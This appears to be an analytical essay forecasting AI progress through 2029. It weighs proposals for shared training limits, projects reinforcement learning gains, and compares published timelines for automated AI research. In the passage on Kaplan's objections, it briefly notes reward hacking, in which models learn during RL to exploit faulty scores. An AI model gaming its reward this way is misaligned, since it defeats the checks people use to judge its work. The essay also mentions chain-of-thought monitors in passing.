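Labs might also choose to slow down. On September 12, while METR was still working inside Anthropic, the company's chief executive called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic has since delayed its next large pretraining run.

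Pachocki's November essay proposes, more specifically, that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and test the safety case for them before anyone uses them.

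Comparing losses between companies would take some work. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If one lab's tokens averaged four characters and another's three, losses of 0.76 and 0.57 per token would both equal 0.19 per character, so the two models would predict the text equally well. Measuring loss per character fixes this, but the labs would also have to test on the same text, and each currently uses its own private code. Labs could also cheat. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as any other.

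Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. His third objection was that if labs agreed to limit only pretraining loss, they would put more effort into RL, which he warns could be a more dangerous path. Reward hacking gives some support to that worry, since RL is the stage in which models learn to exploit faulty scores.

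Moving compute would account for very little of that shift. If pretraining uses only 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's compute, as SemiAnalysis projects, giving all of it to post-training and RL would raise the share for those two uses from 55% to 62%, a 13% increase in their compute. If gains grow with the logarithm of compute, that is worth about a twentieth of the gain from a tenfold increase. Moving researchers and their experiments to RL would have a larger effect, because they might find better algorithms and build better tasks.

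Ivanov's analysis of open models implies that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because roughly half of recent gains came with no improvement in loss. He is unsure how well this would hold under a real cap, when labs could improve only post-training and inference. More effort on RL would make the slowdown smaller than his estimate. But in the chess experiments, base models with more pretraining gained more from RL, so RL's gains might run out sooner for labs stuck with the same base model.

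In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that any limit on the models a lab trains would leave its other research unrestricted. Labs would keep finding better algorithms during a pause and could use them all at once when it ended. He prefers caps on compute, and his second choice is a required delay before deployment. A cap on individual training runs would also fail to restrict much of this research, since frontier models can now come from runs below 1e26 FLOP. Tadepalli favors restricting the compute labs use for research and development, which would slow experiments on both RL and pretraining.

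To enforce such a limit, outsiders would need to see how a lab divides its chips, and companies may resist that. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

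## Projections to the end of 2029

The projection below estimates RL's contribution over the three years from the end of 2026. It depends on how fast compute grows, how fast algorithms improve, and how much each tenfold increase in compute improves the models. Readers who disagree with a number can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### How much effective RL compute could grow

| Assumption | Growth over three years | Running total | Orders of magnitude |
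|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows 2.5-fold a year | 15.6-fold | 15.6-fold | 1.2 |
| RL's share of compute doubles | 2-fold | 31-fold | 1.5 |
| Algorithms need a third as much compute each year | 27-fold | about 840-fold | 2.9 |

The hardware figure is the growth in industry-wide AI chip sales, which is only a proxy for growth in the size of one lab's training runs. The leading labs' compute has grown about fourfold a year, which compounds to about 64-fold over three years. But a lab can add chips without making its runs larger, as Anthropic apparently did for most of its 2026 models.

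The doubling of RL's share of a lab's compute is a guess, and it is possible only if that share is now less than half. SemiAnalysis's 55% figure includes other post-training, so RL alone may take less than half, but no frontier lab has published RL's share.

The efficiency gain is Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining, and nobody has published an equivalent for RL. In a May 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that most pretraining improvements would carry over to RL, but called this very unclear because the two are so different.

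### From compute to capability

Under log-linear returns, every tenfold increase in effective compute for post-training and RL adds the same number of ECI points, which recent history can help estimate roughly. This estimate assumes that half of the 14 ECI points gained each year came from outside pretraining, and that all 7 came from RL. From the start of 2024 to the end of 2026, the share of compute going to post-training and RL rose 11-fold by SemiAnalysis's estimates. Total compute grew fourfold a year, or 64-fold overall, and algorithms improved 27-fold if the threefold annual rate applied then too. Together, these increased effective compute about 19,000-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude a year. At 7 points a year, each tenfold increase added about 5 points.

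At that rate, hardware growth alone adds 6 points by the end of 2029. RL's larger share of compute raises the gain to 7.5 points, and better algorithms raise it to 14.6, or 4.9 points a year, compared with 7 in the recent past. RL's annual contribution falls by about 30% even if returns stay log-linear, because its share of compute can't rise 11-fold again. Estimates of the share of progress that comes from outside pretraining range from about a third to 57%, which would put the three-year gain between 10 and 16 points.

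If the other sources of progress keep adding 7 points a year, the total pace falls from 14 points a year to about 12, or 85% of the recent rate. If the growth of time horizons slows by the same proportion, they double every 4.2 months instead of every 3.6. A 40-hour horizon would then grow about 360-fold by the end of 2029, to roughly seven years of one person's work, compared with 20 years at the current rate. Neither figure is very reliable, because nobody has tests that long and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve.

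The same compute gives a very different result on a fixed set of tasks where the pass rate has a ceiling. The table below uses an S-curve with a 65% ceiling and the steepness of the longest ScaleRL run, but starts from a pass rate of zero. Today's model is halfway to the ceiling on the current tasks. It would need 30 times as much effective compute to get halfway to the ceiling on the harder set, and 1,000 times as much on the hardest.

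| Effective RL compute | Current tasks | Harder tasks | Hardest tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 33% | 0.2% | 0% | 11% |
| 15.6 times | 64% | 16% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 31 times | 65% | 34% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 840 times | 65% | 65% | 28% | 53% |

Hardware growth produces almost all of the possible gain on the current tasks, and everything after that adds less than a point. The average over all three sets keeps rising almost log-linearly, by about 14 points for each tenfold increase. That continued rise depends on labs making harder tasks in time and at the right difficulty. Today's model would learn very little from the harder set, because at a pass rate of 0.2%, a group of 64 attempts has only a 12% chance of containing a success.

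### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption in the log-linear projection.

| Change | Orders of magnitude | ECI points by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| RL's share of compute stops rising | 2.6 | 13.1 |
| A lab's compute grows fourfold a year | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Useful tasks run out after a tenfold increase | 1.0 | 5.0 |
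| Rewards stay confined to checkable work | 2.9 | 7.3, averaged over all work |
| AI research doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 4.4 | 21.8 |

The task row assumes that a lab gains nothing from effective compute beyond ten times today's. Better algorithms don't help in that case, because they only let the model exhaust the same tasks sooner. If tasks ran out after a hundredfold increase instead, the gain would be 10 points.

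For the reward row, suppose that a program can check a third of all valuable work, and that the remaining work gets a quarter of the gain that checkable work gets. The average gain across all work is then half the gain on checkable work (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4). Both fractions are guesses. This problem would barely affect scores on benchmarks such as ECI, which consist mostly of checkable questions.

In the last row, algorithms become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times, which is twice the pace on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress less than doubles, because chips still grow at the old rate. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to go about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, and this projection gives almost the same figure, 3.0. RL's gain would then be 29 points.

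The projection is most sensitive to algorithmic progress, ranging from 7.5 points if progress stops to 29 if it triples. A shortage of tasks could lower it the most, while RL's share now has little effect.

### Published forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Most published forecasts are about when AI will automate research or office work, so they cannot be compared directly with a gain in ECI points. Several of the most prominent also predict much faster progress than this projection does.

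The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

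Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They used several methods to turn the new figure and other data into dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
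|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each added ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

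The methods share some evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The model's date is only the median, and it moves later when the group also requires the model to match a smaller speed-up in May.

AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a system that a company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) showed a simple way to calculate such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that an automated coder would make it 20 times as fast, and that the speedup factor minus 1 was doubling every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or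 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Lifland's dates were later than the model's, partly because the model assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. That assumption leaves out a possible shortage of tasks, the largest risk in the table above.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His forecast of November 18 is a judgment about the same evidence, not the output of a model. He also worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

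Dwarkesh Patel's forecast changed more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), he wrote that he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He argues from progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school contests in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Critics say that AI still can't invent important new theories. Patel replies that AI labs mostly need methods that train better models, and that they can test whether a method works without a theory of why it does.

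In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enormously over the next three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Neither derives his probability from a formula, but they agree that even Erdil's figure is high enough to call for a serious plan.

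People who train models also disagree. John Schulman said in September that AI might beat top human experts at all work done on a computer in only three to four years, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on Schulman's discussion with Patel. That would be late 2029 or 2030. Nathan Lambert expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. But he argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) that this will make experiments easier without making the models very different in kind.

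In the forecast with the latest dates, *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that funding can't keep compute growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. He gives no probability that AI will reach human level first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has since grown quickly, which makes such a success easier to achieve, but keeping the current pace still depends on it.

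Much of the disagreement among forecasters comes from extending different recent rates of improvement. The worked projection starts from an industry-wide rate of 14 ECI points a year. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score on AECI, a different scale, went from rising about 15 points a year to about 29. Extending the faster rate and adding further acceleration from AI research gives dates in 2027 or 2028, while extending an industry-wide average without that feedback loop gives much later dates.

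### How earlier forecasts have done

Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs, probably by 2026, and this was about right. Josh You thought a slowdown might follow. None has appeared, but he hedged that prediction, so this is only weak evidence against his view.

The steady growth in time horizons so far fits Greenblatt's guess that gains are log-linear in RL compute. But outsiders don't know how much RL compute the labs have used, and poor returns to compute combined with faster algorithmic progress could have produced the same growth.

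Toby Ord's main claim, about the gain from compute alone, could also be correct under that explanation. Overall progress has not slowed as he expected, but algorithms and longer reasoning may have made up the difference. His forecast and Greenblatt's will stay unresolved until a lab publishes the amount of RL compute used for several models.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gave as its best guess that the doubling time of time horizons would return from about 3.5 months to 7 during 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. The latest reported figure is still 3.6 months, so the slowdown has not appeared in 2026, though it could still come in 2027. The essay also estimated that models would need a horizon of about six months before they roughly doubled the pace of research at AI companies. But METR found progress at Anthropic about twice as fast when public models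 had horizons of about a week.

One possible sign of a slowdown, noticed by a commenter on the essay, is that 80% time horizons seemed to return to their older, slower trend after o3, while 50% horizons kept growing rapidly. The two had previously moved together. This could mean that newer models attempt harder work without becoming equally reliable, or it could be noise in a test suite with too few long tasks.

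Cotra's January forecast was too cautious, but not by much relative to the range she gave, since the work week reported in November is close to her 80th percentile.

Patel's short-term caution has held up better than his longer forecast, since AI has not automated most office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But he has abandoned the idea that AI must learn as people do before it can automate AI research. The evidence on whether it must is mixed, since models have done poorly on METR's judgment tasks.

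The *AI 2027* scenario is the hardest to score. It described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%. In November, the group calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario.

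Both can be true, because benchmarks and research speed are different measures. On real work, the scenario looks far too optimistic. Naam calculates that the task lengths it implies are 111 and 114 times as long as those that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Those internal estimates are fragile, but they would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 to close the gap. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, but its authors have seen no sign of that.

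### What to watch in 2027

By late 2027, these measures should give different readings under the three positions:

| Measure | Gains continue or speed up | Gains slow | Gains stay close to trained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon, about 40 hours in November 2026 | 400 hours or more | About 130 hours or less | Close to 400 hours, with little progress on judgment tasks |
| Growth in Anthropic's AECI | 29 points a year or more | Back toward 15 | Near 29, with weak gains on work outside the tests |
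| OpenAI agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour research tasks, 46% in October 2026 | Above 80% | Little above 50% | Large gains on some kinds of task and almost none on others |

The two horizon figures come from doubling every 3.6 months and every 7 months. The 80% comes from extending the rise in the odds of success between March and October 2026. That comparison is fair only if OpenAI keeps its method and mix of tasks the same.

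Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both predictions would test transfer. If one general model did both without training for each game and chore, that would be strong evidence against the third position. Success that required months of training on each one would support that position.

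Signs of accelerating research might appear inside the labs first. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, interviewed in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), suggests watching for a sharp rise in the efficiency gains that pretraining teams measure. In September he didn't consider the labs' published data strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent.

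A deliberate slowdown would make results from 2027 much harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project assumes no slowdown in its forecasts, but Anthropic has already delayed a large pretraining run and OpenAI has proposed shared limits. If labs hold back, slower benchmark growth will look like diminishing returns. The best way to tell the two apart would be for a lab to publish scores for two models trained from the same base, with the same tasks and algorithm, but one with ten times as much RL compute.
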